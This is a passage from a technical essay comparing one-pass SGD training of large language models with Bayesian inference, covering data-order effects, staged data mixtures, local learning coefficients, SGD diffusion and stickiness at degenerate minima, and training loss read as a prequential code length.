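In a shallow direction with $\eta c=10^{-6}$, about 70% of an example's influence would remain after 350,000 steps, roughly the length of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's whole run. SGD therefore weights examples nearly equally in the directions where it has learned least, and mainly by recency in the directions it has already learned. The details peculiar to one example fade, but later examples keep renewing the regularities they share with it.

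A real model's loss has different curvatures in different directions. In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added up the effect of old noise across directions for one-pass linear regression with power-law curvatures. The total decays as a power of elapsed training time instead of geometrically. If the $j$th curvature is proportional to $j^{-2}$, a batch's contribution to the final error falls about 32-fold for each tenfold increase in the time since training used it.

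Lowering the learning rate makes late examples move the weights less, but also erase less of what came before. These effects cancel exactly in a direction of curvature $c$ when the learning rate $\eta_t$ satisfies $\eta_t c=1/t$. Every example then has the same influence on the final weight, as in the Kalman filter. A rate that falls to a tenth of its peak over hundreds of thousands of steps is far from meeting this condition, and no single schedule could meet it for every curvature.

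Weight decay adds forgetting of its own, even in directions with no curvature. In AdamW, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the decay setting. The final weights are then a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update $i$ has the coefficient

$$c_i=\eta_i\lambda\prod_{j>i}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

With a constant learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ and a weight decay setting of 0.1, the first update would shrink to 0.09% of its original size by the end of a 350,000-step run. Weight decay also has a Bayesian use in Ollivier's correspondence. Fading memory reduces the influence of the prior along with that of the old data, and weight decay maintains the prior's influence by steadily pulling the weights towards the prior's centre.

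### Order effects in shuffled text

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured this forgetting in shuffled pretraining. They trained models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights, then calculated each final model's loss on its own training batches, in training order. If order made no difference, the curve would be flat apart from noise.

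After training, the model's loss on early batches was similar to its loss on unseen text, and lower on some later batches. The loss was not always lowest on the last batches. In runs where the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, the model did best on batches from just before the drop, because later batches hardly changed the weights.

The coefficients $c_i$ explain much of the curve's shape, but early batches were forgotten more than the coefficients alone predict. Bergsma and colleagues attribute this to changes in the loss surface, which make an old update less useful even if it is still present in the weights. After they corrected for how far into training each batch came, the predicted and measured shapes correlated at about 0.98.

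The dip became smaller as the number of tokens per weight rose. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model made the dip larger, since each expert was then trained on fewer tokens. The final function therefore depends on the order of shuffled data, but the measured effect is on the model's retention of particular batches. Order matters more for a fact that appears in one document than for a fact that appears in thousands, because those thousands are spread over the whole run.

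A short calculation shows why shuffling limits the damage. Take one SGD step on batch $A$ and then one on batch $B$, and compare the result with the opposite order. To second order in the learning rate, the weights differ by

$$\eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A-H_A\,g_B)$$

where $g$ is a batch's gradient and $H$ its matrix of curvatures. Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, used this expression to study training on several types of data. If both batches are random draws from the same source, either is equally likely to come first, so the difference averages to zero. If $A$ is always web text and $B$ always mathematics, it generally doesn't, and the effects of many steps can add up.

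*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports an extreme case of such accumulation in networks trained on arithmetic modulo 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible inputs. With either of two fixed orders, repeated in every epoch, networks reached 99.5% test accuracy within 659 epochs. When the same examples were reshuffled each epoch, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. The experiment shows that order alone can decide whether a network generalises, but the effect requires repeating the same order hundreds of times, which is impossible in a single pass.

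### Traces of deliberate stages

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for traces of training order in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each with questions and answers about a different set of famous people, and went over each stage's data five times. They replaced the names with random aliases so that the model couldn't use what it had learned about these people in earlier training. Afterwards, they asked the model about the aliases in a new format and recorded its activations.

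The average activations for the six groups of people lay along a line in training order. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could distinguish people in the first stage from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people it hadn't been trained on. Training on one stage again moved its group to the recent end of the line. The effect also appeared when training made a single pass over more varied examples in each stage.

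After thirty more epochs on all six sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy had fallen only to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A posterior over the weights would contain no trace of the training order, because the aliases were random and only the order distinguished the groups. The experiment doesn't establish that the trace affects the model's behaviour. The model could report which of two stages an alias came from with 80% accuracy, but only after extra training to do so.

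When the group mixed the data from the start, probes scored 50%. The model had then seen all six sets equally recently on average, so the probes had no difference in timing to detect. This result is more a check on the method than a measurement of shuffled training, and it leaves open whether the model encodes when it last saw each individual.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested deliberate ordering over a whole pretraining run. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens, using the same samples either in random order or sorted by one of three measures: the age at which people learn the words, word frequency, and verb variety. They also compared the random and verb-variety orders on a model with a billion weights.

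According to a statistical model fitted to their training, the smallest networks went through the same sequence of phases under every data order but spent different amounts of time in each. Order affected small models more than large ones. Late in training, the loss of small models trained on randomly ordered data rose again, while sorting the data seemed to protect against this. By 410 million weights, the differences in stability were small.

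Some specific skills changed more. Averaged over model sizes, sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question construction by about 9 percentage points, and sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. The improvement from verb variety didn't appear at 410 million weights. Sorting also changed when the models saw each type of document. The frequency order put much of the computer code early, for example. So the experiment can't separate the effect of the language's difficulty from the other effects of reordering.

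Rukhovich and colleagues tested a smaller intervention on a small GPT-2 model trained on equal amounts of English and Russian. They continued training from several checkpoints for two periods of 4,000 steps, one with more English and the other with more Russian, and tried both orders. The totals for each language were equal in every run. Models generally did better on the language that dominated the second period. Compared with an even mixture throughout, the losses changed by 0.019 to 0.035 nats per token when the intervention began after 2,000 steps, and by 0.004 to 0.013 when it began after 20,000.

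### Saving the best data for last

Developers exploit recency by changing the data mixture during training. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes models whose mixture changed after 60% and 80% of training and again for the last 380 billion tokens. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), a report on two small models built by one person, describes three training phases. The last phase was 5% of the 805 billion tokens and included formal proofs and competition mathematics.

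*Maximize Your Data's Potential* (Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test of what this achieves. It trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, either in random order or in two phases. Each dataset had the same total weight in both cases, but the second phase raised the share of mathematics from 2.9% to 24%.

| Order | MMLU (exam questions) | Reasoning | GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | Code | Average |
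|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.49 | 59.69 | 30.86 | 35.55 | 51.12 |
| Two phases | 56.28 | 60.34 | 40.33 | 38.33 | 52.86 |

The average rose by a relative 3.4%. *Nemotron-H* gives the same figure for a model and run of the same size, so it is probably not independent confirmation. Almost all the gain came from mathematics and code, and general knowledge didn't change. The second phase also contained all the data normally used for fine-tuning, which may explain part of the improvement on word problems.

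Placing data late in training doesn't always help, because the learning rate is usually falling at the same time. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports over 250 runs that varied both. In the main experiments, models already trained on web text were trained further on a fixed budget of web text and mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this further training, introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. With a constant learning rate, saving it for the end was best. The lowest losses came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics was introduced and reducing it only over the last 10 to 40% of the remaining steps.

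*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found a similar interaction. Raising the share of curated data in the final 10% of training helped when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly lowered scores when the rate had been falling on a cosine schedule. Bergsma and colleagues could predict the best position from their curve for shuffled data. When they inserted 5 billion tokens of code-rich text into different tenths of a 50-billion-token run, the text helped most where the curve was lowest.

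In the theory of Zhu and colleagues, good data differ from bad only in having less noise. With a constant learning rate and batch size, the good data should come last, because noise from the final steps has the least time to fade. Growing the batch size serves the same purpose as the Kalman filter's shrinking steps. If it grows at the best possible rate and noise is the main obstacle, the good data work equally well anywhere in the order.

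A posterior conditioned on the same tokens would be the same for both of Feng and colleagues' data orders, so the whole 9.5-point gap on GSM8K is a departure from order-independence. Measurements on shuffled pretraining show no effect of that size. Models remember some late batches somewhat better, and this advantage shrinks as tokens per parameter increase. Describing staged training as a tempered posterior that gives late documents extra weight would require working out the tempering separately for each training recipe, because the learning-rate schedule determines whether a late position adds or removes weight.

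## A posterior local to the current weights

A pretrained network's weights depend on the order of its data and on when training stopped, so it is hard to defend treating them as a draw from a posterior over all the weights it could have learned. A more modest approach applies Bayesian tools only to weights near those training has reached. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

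### Free energy

The posterior probability of a region of weights depends on how well the weights in it fit the data and on how much room they take up. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, express both through the region's free energy:

$$F_n=-\log\int_{\text{region}}e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L_n(w)$ the average loss on them and $\varphi(w)$ the prior density of the weights. A region with lower free energy has more posterior probability.

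When $n$ is large, nearly all of the integral comes from weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the region's lowest loss. The volume of this set shrinks roughly as $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. If $w^*$ is the best point in the region, then

$$F_n\approx nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n$$

If a model has a single weight $w$ and its excess loss is $w^2$, the excess loss stays below $\varepsilon$ as long as $|w|<\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the excess loss is $w^4$, the condition becomes $|w|<\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda$ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. For $d$ weights and a loss that grows quadratically in every direction, $\lambda=d/2$. Neural networks have many degenerate directions, in which the loss is flatter than quadratic, and these make $\lambda$ smaller, which is the sense in which a region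 with low $\lambda$ is simple.

Suppose region A has a loss of 1.301 nats per token and $\lambda=1{,}000$, while region B has a loss of 1.300 nats per token and $\lambda=2{,}000$. Each entry below is in nats.

| Tokens | Penalty for A's higher loss | Penalty for B's higher $\lambda$ | Region with more posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 13,800 | A |
| 16.6 million | 16,600 | 16,600 | tie |
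| 100 million | 100,000 | 18,400 | B |
| 33 trillion | 33 billion | 31,100 | B |

The simpler region has more posterior probability until $n$ passes about 16.6 million. The switch is abrupt, since another 1% of data shifts the log odds by about 156 nats. The 10-million-bit handicap in the earlier example was fixed, but here the penalty for complexity grows logarithmically with $n$, because more data require more precise weights. After 33 trillion tokens, a difference of 1,000 in $\lambda$ offsets a loss gap of only about a billionth of a nat per token.

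The formula is an approximation for a fixed network and a very large $n$. The terms it leaves out hardly grow with $n$, but they may grow with the number of weights. Since $\log n$ is only 31 at 33 trillion tokens, those terms could matter in a network with a trillion weights.

The table may not give the timeline of a training run, even though $n$ also tracks training time in a single pass. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) warn against equating the two. In their account, $\lambda$ ranks regions that fit the data about equally well, but when the weights move from one region to another depends on the training dynamics.

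### Sampling around a checkpoint

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a transformer. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced an estimate that needs only the loss of weights near a checkpoint $w^*$. It draws weights from a local posterior,

$$p(w)\propto\exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

in which $\beta$ scales the evidence up or down and $\gamma$ sets the strength of a pull back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is $n\beta$ times the amount by which the average loss of the sampled weights exceeds the loss at $w^*$. In the one-weight examples, that average excess is $1/2$ divided by $n\beta$ for $w^2$ and $1/4$ divided by $n\beta$ for $w^4$, so with a weak pull the estimate recovers $\lambda$ in both cases.

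The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient of a small batch, adds the pull and then adds random noise of equal size in every direction.

The theory recommends $\beta=1/\log n$, which for a million examples makes $n\beta$ about 72,000. Sampling works better when the data has less weight, and Chen and Murfet report using $n\beta=10$ for Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights. The data then has the weight of only ten examples, so the sampler explores a far broader distribution than any posterior conditioned on a training corpus. The chains also run for only 100 steps. With $\gamma=300$ and the smaller of the two step sizes Chen and Murfet mention, a chain that starts at the checkpoint reaches only about a quarter of the variance it would eventually have in a flat direction.

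### Checkpoints that are not at a minimum

The definition of $\lambda$ requires a local minimum. Suppose the loss around the checkpoint is a plain slope with a gradient of length $g$. The sampler drifts downhill until the pull back toward the checkpoint balances the gradient, and the estimate is $-(n\beta g)^2/\gamma$. With the Pythia settings and $g=1$, that is $-1/3$, which makes no sense as a rate at which volume shrinks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* lists negative estimates as a known symptom of a checkpoint that isn't near a minimum. In a real network, the curved directions contribute positive amounts that can outweigh the slope's negative contribution, so a positive estimate doesn't show that the checkpoint is at a minimum. A stronger pull reduces the drift, but it can also outweigh the data, and the estimate then reflects little of the local geometry.

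Chen and Murfet offer a reason why the estimate can still be meaningful. They split the distribution of text into patterns, which they call modes, and rank them by strength. They prove that if removing the weak modes barely changes the model's gradients and log-probabilities, it barely changes the estimate either. The sampler then measures the loss surface of a simplified language that contains only the strong modes. A checkpoint could be near a minimum of that surface while still descending the real one, and $\beta$ controls how much detail the simplified language includes.

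This is a plausible account of what an estimate means for an unfinished model, but the proof has a demanding condition. With the Pythia settings, the curvature of the loss must stay below 30. Chen and Murfet found no curvature measurements for large transformers, and cite a value of 150 for an image classifier with 270,000 weights. The proof also doesn't establish that any given checkpoint minimises the simplified loss, so that would need a separate check.

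### How far to trust the samplers

Deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, are a rare case in which mathematicians know the exact $\lambda$. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers on such networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights. Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. A version of SGLD that rescales its steps as the RMSProp optimiser does was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. When its step size was too large, its estimates were orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of $d/2$, which makes the failure easy to spot even on networks whose exact $\lambda$ is unknown.

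Each chain in the benchmark started from the exact solution, which is a much easier starting point than a half-trained checkpoint. The good results also lack a theoretical explanation, because the usual convergence proofs require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance, and the loss of a linear network with $M$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2M$. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that small batches remove the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling. For transformers, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) recommends plotting each chain's running estimate to catch chains that diverge, fail to settle or leave the region.

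Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated $\lambda$ for models as large as Pythia-6.9B in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. No exact values are available at that size, so they used compression as a check. They rounded a model's weights to fewer and fewer permitted values until its loss had risen by 0.5 nats. Checkpoints with higher estimates of $\lambda$ needed finer rounding, and the relationship was linear over much of training, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. However, the fit leaves out some checkpoints, and 0.5 nats is a large increase in loss for a language model. The result supports using the estimates to rank checkpoints of one model. It is weaker evidence for their absolute size, and Urdshals and colleagues expect a gap between the estimated and true values.

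The estimates rose during training. The free energy predicts this rise if additional data favor more complex regions, but almost any account of learning would predict it too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 230 times as many weights as the largest Pythia model in the study.

### Diffusion through a porous medium

Sampling around a checkpoint describes the nearby weights, but it doesn't show whether SGD visits them in proportion to their posterior probability. In 2017, Mandt and colleagues derived an approximate match between the posterior and the distribution of weights that SGD visits at a constant learning rate, but only around bowl-shaped minima. In *Almost Bayesian* (2026), Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to extend this result to degenerate minima.

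They model late training as diffusion through a porous medium, such as water seeping through soil, with the low-loss weights as the pores. In open water, a particle's typical distance from its starting point grows as the square root of time. Dead ends and narrow passages slow it down. For the distance that the weights move, Hennick and De Baerdemacker give

$$R(t)\propto t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)}$$

where the spectral dimension $d_s$ measures how quickly SGD spreads into weights it hasn't visited. For TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, the exponent was 0.33. Ten times as many steps would then carry the weights about 2.1 times as far, compared with 3.2 times in ordinary diffusion.

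The curve fits three small language models closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 for each. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated $d_s$ from the fitted exponent and the estimated $\lambda$ instead of measuring it independently, so the fit is evidence for a power law but not for the role of $\lambda$ in it. For the same reason, their prediction that $d_s$ never exceeds $\lambda$ only means that the weights spread no faster than in ordinary diffusion.

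If SGD reaches a steady state in some region, the theory gives its distribution there as

$$p_s(w)\propto e^{-L_n(w)/D}=\left(e^{-nL_n(w)}\right)^{1/(nD)}$$

with one constant, the friction, set to 1. The expression in brackets is the likelihood of the training data, so this is a tempered posterior. The diffusion coefficient $D$ depends on $\lambda$, on $d_s$ and on the length scale at which one looks. The tempering therefore varies from region to region with how easily SGD moves through them, and SGD can end up in accessible regions more often than their posterior probability warrants.

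To test this, they trained 500 small networks for 200 epochs on 512 points forming two interlocking crescents, then grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD over-represented one cluster compared with an approximate posterior from SGLD. After they corrected for the tempering, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose the length scale by checking how well the theory then matched SGD's distribution, and they started the posterior sampler from solutions SGD had already found.

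The derivation assumes plain SGD with large batches and a small learning rate. The weights must be near a critical point, where the gradient is zero, and $\lambda$ must be roughly constant nearby. A steady state must also exist, a condition included in the paper's abstract ("if it exists"). Pretraining meets few of these conditions. It usually uses Adam or a variant, which the theory doesn't cover. For their experiments, Hennick and De Baerdemacker took language models that had already converged and trained them for another 1,000 steps at a tiny learning rate. They also show that there is no steady state if the weights have even a small steady drift on top of the diffusion and nothing confines them. A network whose loss is still falling probably has such a drift.

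### Where SGD gets stuck

Even with more time, SGD may not spread out like a posterior. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* reports experiments with only one or two weights, which make it easy to plot the posterior next to the training results. In one, a barrier separated a bowl-shaped minimum from a degenerate one. With a large enough learning rate, the runs left the bowl at a constant rate until nearly all had reached the degenerate minimum, where the posterior also concentrates. When both minima were degenerate, no run crossed from the less degenerate minimum to the more degenerate one, although the posterior moved to it as data accumulated.

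In two dimensions, the best weights formed a line with one especially degenerate point on it. If the loss was bowl-shaped across the line, SGD zigzagged along the line towards that point. If the loss was flatter than a bowl, SGD stopped wherever it reached the line, even though no barrier blocked its path to the point.

The reason is that SGD's noise comes from the gradients of individual examples, which can also vanish. Suppose a model predicts $y$ as $wx$ when $y is just noise. The gradient on one example is proportional to $(wx-y)\,x$, so noise in $y$ keeps moving the weight even at the best value, $w=0$. If the model predicts $w^2x$ instead, the gradient gains a factor of $2w$, so at $w=0$ it is zero for every example and the weight stays there. For models of this kind, the post shows that the variance of the noise near a critical point is proportional to the curvature, so the noise disappears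 in flat directions.

Noise of equal strength in every direction, as in SGLD, has a different effect. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studies weights that start at zero loss and move under such noise. In the limit he derives, the weights move into increasingly degenerate parts of the zero-loss set, and the pull toward those parts grows without bound as the weights approach them. In *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, Wang and Zhu (2026) calculate the average time to leave a region over a barrier of fixed height. At a low noise temperature $T$, this time is proportional to $T^{\lambda-d/2}$, apart from a logarithmic correction and a factor that depends on the barrier. At $T=0.001$, lowering $\lambda$ by 1 multiplies the time by roughly 1,000.

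Under uniform noise, the weights stay longest in the regions that a posterior favours among equally good fits. In the SGD experiments, the weights could stay in a region just because it was degenerate, even if another region had far more posterior probability. Neither theorem covers SGD's own noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* gives some hope that the posterior picture holds for noisy data like text. In those networks, when the labels are noisy, SGD's final distribution for each feature approximates a Boltzmann distribution, the form that a tempered posterior takes. Without label noise, the final distribution is the same as in training without SGD noise.

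Degenerate regions can also delay training long before the weights reach a minimum. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) compares two kinds of saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction leads down. At an ordinary saddle, the weights move away at a speed proportional to their distance $x$ from it, so $x$ takes about 14 units of time to grow from a millionth to 1. At a degenerate saddle, the speed might be proportional to $x^2$, and the same growth takes about a million units. Sparse parity has a degenerate saddle, so a network on the long plateau before it learns the parity could look simple by its estimated $\lambda$.

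### Stopping while the loss is still falling

Most of these results concern weights at or near a critical point, but a large language model may never get close to a minimum. If it doesn't, an analysis of volumes around the optimum describes a region that the weights haven't reached. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* acknowledges this limitation for its own experiments.

One possible reply is that gradient noise makes many directions effectively flat. At a given learning rate and batch size, SGD can't reliably keep improvements smaller than the noise in its steps. It might therefore wander among weights with slightly different losses as though the losses were equal. The arguments about volume would then apply once the loss reached this noise floor, long before a true minimum.

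However, a small slope can outweigh the noise over a long run, because the noise averages out. If the gradient in some direction is only a hundredth of the noise in one batch, then after 350,000 steps the slope has moved the weights about six times as far as the noise has. The model is slowly learning in that direction, even though it looks flat from one step to the next. The noise floor also falls whenever developers lower the learning rate or enlarge the batches, so a direction that was effectively flat in the middle of a run may not be flat at the end.

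An equilibrium with gradient noise would also be much broader than the Bayesian posterior. If the noise were uniform, the average excess loss at equilibrium would be $\lambda$ divided by an effective number of examples. In the OLMo 1B runs of Merrill and colleagues, lowering the learning rate to zero cut the loss by 0.057 nats at the smallest batch size. If all of that reduction came from removing noise, and $\lambda$ had its largest possible value of about half a billion, the effective number of examples would be about 9 billion, far fewer than the 608 billion tokens the model had trained on. A more realistic $\lambda$ would make it smaller still. With so few effective examples, simplicity would count for much more than it does under Bayes' rule.

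If training stops while the model is still improving, a local posterior is most plausible in the steep directions of the loss. The weights settle quickly in those directions, then fluctuate around values that shift as the rest of the network learns. A tempered posterior approximates these fluctuations reasonably well, at least for plain SGD. But the data already determine the weights closely in the steep directions, so the choice of prior hardly matters there. In the shallow directions, where different functions still fit almost equally well, the weights haven't had time to reach the equilibrium that a local posterior describes.

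The local learning coefficient is still worth measuring because it can detect changes in a network during training that don't show up in the loss curve. But it can't establish that training reached a region because that region had a high posterior probability. That would require the free energies of other regions that training never entered, which the sampler can't estimate because it is pulled back toward the checkpoint where it started.

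## The training loss as a code length

We can also compare SGD with Bayesian inference without knowing anything about the weights, by measuring how well each predicts the corpus while learning from it.

### The chain rule

Suppose a Bayesian starts with a prior density $\varphi(w)$ over weights and then reads documents $d_1,\dots,d_n$. The probability of all the documents, averaged over the prior, is the marginal likelihood:

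$$Z_n=\int\varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(d_i\mid w)\,dw$$

Before any documents arrive, $Z_0=1$. Each new document multiplies the marginal likelihood by

$$\frac{Z_n}{Z_{n-1}}=\int P(d_n\mid w)\left[\frac{\varphi(w)\prod_{i<n}P(d_i\mid w)}{Z_{n-1}}\right]dw$$

The expression in brackets is the posterior after $n-1$ documents, so the ratio is the posterior predictive probability of the next one. When we multiply the first $n$ ratios together, everything cancels except $Z_n$, which gives

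$$-\log Z_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log P(d_i\mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1})$$

For example, if a coin whose bias has a uniform prior lands heads, heads, tails, the one-step-ahead probabilities are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, and their product is 1/12. Integrating $p^2(1-p)$ over all biases $p$ also gives 1/12.

### The same sum for SGD

The right-hand side is the sum of the learner's losses on each document, measured before the learner trains on that document. The losses logged during a single epoch of language model training form the same kind of sum, because the program computes each batch's loss before updating the weights on that batch.

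That sum is also the length of a compressed file. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can store a token in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits if the model gave it probability $p$. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same untrained network, random seed and training program, but only the sender has the corpus. The sender encodes the first batch using the untrained network's predictions. The receiver decodes it, and both train on it, so they have identical weights for coding the next batch and never need to transmit them. Statisticians call this a prequential code, short for "predictive sequential". *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle to A. P. Dawid in 1984. Compressed this way, Kimi K2's training corpus of roughly 62 terabytes of text would have taken up at least 3.6 terabytes.

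Losses from a second pass don't belong in the sum, because the receiver already has that text and repeating it adds almost nothing to the file. For a partly repeated corpus like MAI-Base-1's, the code length is the sum of the losses from the first time the model sees each piece of text.

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) used the method on image classifiers and compressed the MNIST labels to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original size. Before predicting each new block of labels, they could train the classifier on all the earlier examples for as long as they wanted. A language model gets only one gradient step per batch, so its code length also reflects how slowly gradient descent learns.

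Any learner that makes predictions in sequence has a code length, whether or not it is Bayesian. So we can compare SGD's code length with a Bayesian learner's, in nats, without assuming that SGD is approximately Bayesian.

### What learning costs

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected code length into the unpredictability of the text and the sum of the model's divergences from the true distribution at each step. The first part is the same for every learner. The second includes any excess loss that even the best predictor in the learner's class would have, and the rest is the extra code length due to learning.

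For a regular Bayesian model with $d$ parameters, whose loss grows quadratically in every direction from the best parameters, the extra code length from having to learn the parameters is the free-energy penalty with $\lambda=d/2$, or about $\frac d2\log n$ nats after $n$ observations. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby derive this result in *Predictability, complexity and learning* and show that the learning curve is the derivative of this extra length, so observation $n$ takes about $d/(2n)$ more nats to encode than it would with the best parameters.

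Language models' losses fall more slowly, roughly as a power of the amount of data. Suppose the excess loss at token $n$ is $400\,n^{-0.28}$ nats. Adding it up over $N$ tokens gives

$$\int_0^N 400\,n^{-0.28}\,dn=\frac{400}{0.72}\,N^{0.72}$$

The table compares this with a regular Bayesian model that has 10 billion parameters. The numbers are illustrative, and all costs are in nats.

| Tokens | Total cost, power law | Total cost, Bayesian | Excess loss per token at that point, power law | Excess loss per token at that point, Bayesian |
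|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{12}$ | $2.4\times10^{11}$ | $1.4\times10^{11}$ | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| $10^{13}$ | $1.3\times10^{12}$ | $1.5\times10^{11}$ | 0.09 | 0.0005 |

With ten times as much text, the power-law total grows more than fivefold and the Bayesian total grows by 8%. These growth rates are more reliable than the totals, because the Bayesian formula leaves out terms that don't grow with $n$ but can amount to several nats per parameter.

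The Bayesian learner in the table averages over all the weights that are still plausible. Under the posterior picture, training instead returns a single draw from the posterior, which predicts less well than the average. In a regular model, predicting each token with a fresh draw would double the excess code length, to about $2.8\times10^{11}$ nats at $10^{12}$ tokens. That is more than the power-law learner's excess at the same token count, so only the second row clearly distinguishes SGD from posterior sampling.

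### Whether a power law rules out Bayesian learning

The 0.28 in the example stands in for an exponent that researchers usually fit to the final losses of many runs of different lengths. The learning rate typically falls at the end of each run. The code length depends on the loss throughout one run, which needn't follow the same curve as the final losses. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using the Pythia models. A published scaling law implied that the area between the loss curve and the final loss would grow as $D^{0.63}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. The recorded losses gave an exponent of 0.5 ± 0.1.

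A power law doesn't rule out Bayesian learning either, because logarithmic growth in the extra code length assumes a fixed, finite number of parameters. Bialek and colleagues consider richer model classes, in which the prior probability of models within divergence $D_{KL}$ of the truth falls roughly as $e^{-B/D_{KL}^{\mu}}$, for positive constants $B$ and $\mu$. The extra code length under Bayesian learning is then proportional to $N^{\mu/(\mu+1)}$. A $\mu$ of about 2.6 would give the exponent of 0.72 in the example.

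Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a source of this kind that resembles language in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*. Each sentence expresses a fact in some syntactic form. The syntax has finitely many parameters, but new facts keep appearing, at a falling rate controlled by a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For an ideal Bayesian coding $N$ sentences, they bound the excess code length per sentence by the sum of a syntax term that falls as $1/N$ and a knowledge term that falls as $N^{\alpha-1}$, ignoring logarithms. The bound on the total excess therefore grows as $N^\alpha$. A power-law loss curve could arise simply because the world has a long tail of facts.

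### A limit that holds for any finite network

The weights of a trained network can store only finitely many facts, which puts a ceiling on the Bayesian cost. The marginal likelihood is an average over the prior, so it is at least as large as the contribution of any single hypothesis. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 Z_n\;\le\;nL_n(w)+\log_2\frac1{P(w)}$$

for every setting of the weights $w$, with the average loss $L_n$ in bits. If the prior is uniform over all patterns of $d$ 16-bit weights, the last term is $16d$ bits however long the corpus is. Such a Bayesian pays at most 16 bits per weight more than someone who had the final trained network from the beginning. SGD pays the area between its training curve and the final network's average loss on the same text. If that area exceeds 16 bits per weight, the Bayesian has the shorter code.

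The test is easy for small models that train for a long time. The ceiling for K2-Horizon's smallest model is 0.0035 bits per token. SGD almost certainly exceeds it, because its loss only has to average 0.35 bits per token above the final level over the first 1% of the run. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ceiling of 0.78 bits per token, calculated earlier, is too loose to show which learner does better.

The Pythia measurements fall in between. The fit in Finzi and colleagues' 2025 paper gives an area of about 19 bits per weight for a model with a billion weights trained on 20 tokens per weight, and about 6 for one with 10 billion weights. The smaller model is barely over the limit, and a Bayesian who predicted from single posterior draws might have done no better.

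This Bayesian is theoretical, since nobody could average over $2^{16d}$ networks. Its prior also differs from the one in the posterior picture, which comes from randomly initialised networks. But the comparison shows that when a small network trains on enough text, one-pass SGD predicts its corpus worse than Bayesian inference with the same network could.

A training run can have a longer code and still end at the same function. If gradient noise raised the loss of OLMo 1B by 0.057 nats throughout the main part of Merrill and colleagues' run, it added about 50 bits per weight to the code. Lowering the learning rate then removed the excess loss in the last 50 billion tokens. The code length still includes the extra bits because it sums the loss over all of training, but the posterior picture is only about the final network.

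### Training speed as evidence

Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, use the chain rule to relate marginal likelihood to training speed. A model that predicts well after only a few examples has a small area under its Bayesian learning curve, and therefore a high marginal likelihood. They suggest that the area under an ordinary training curve might also show which models will generalise, since Bayesians often choose between models by marginal likelihood.

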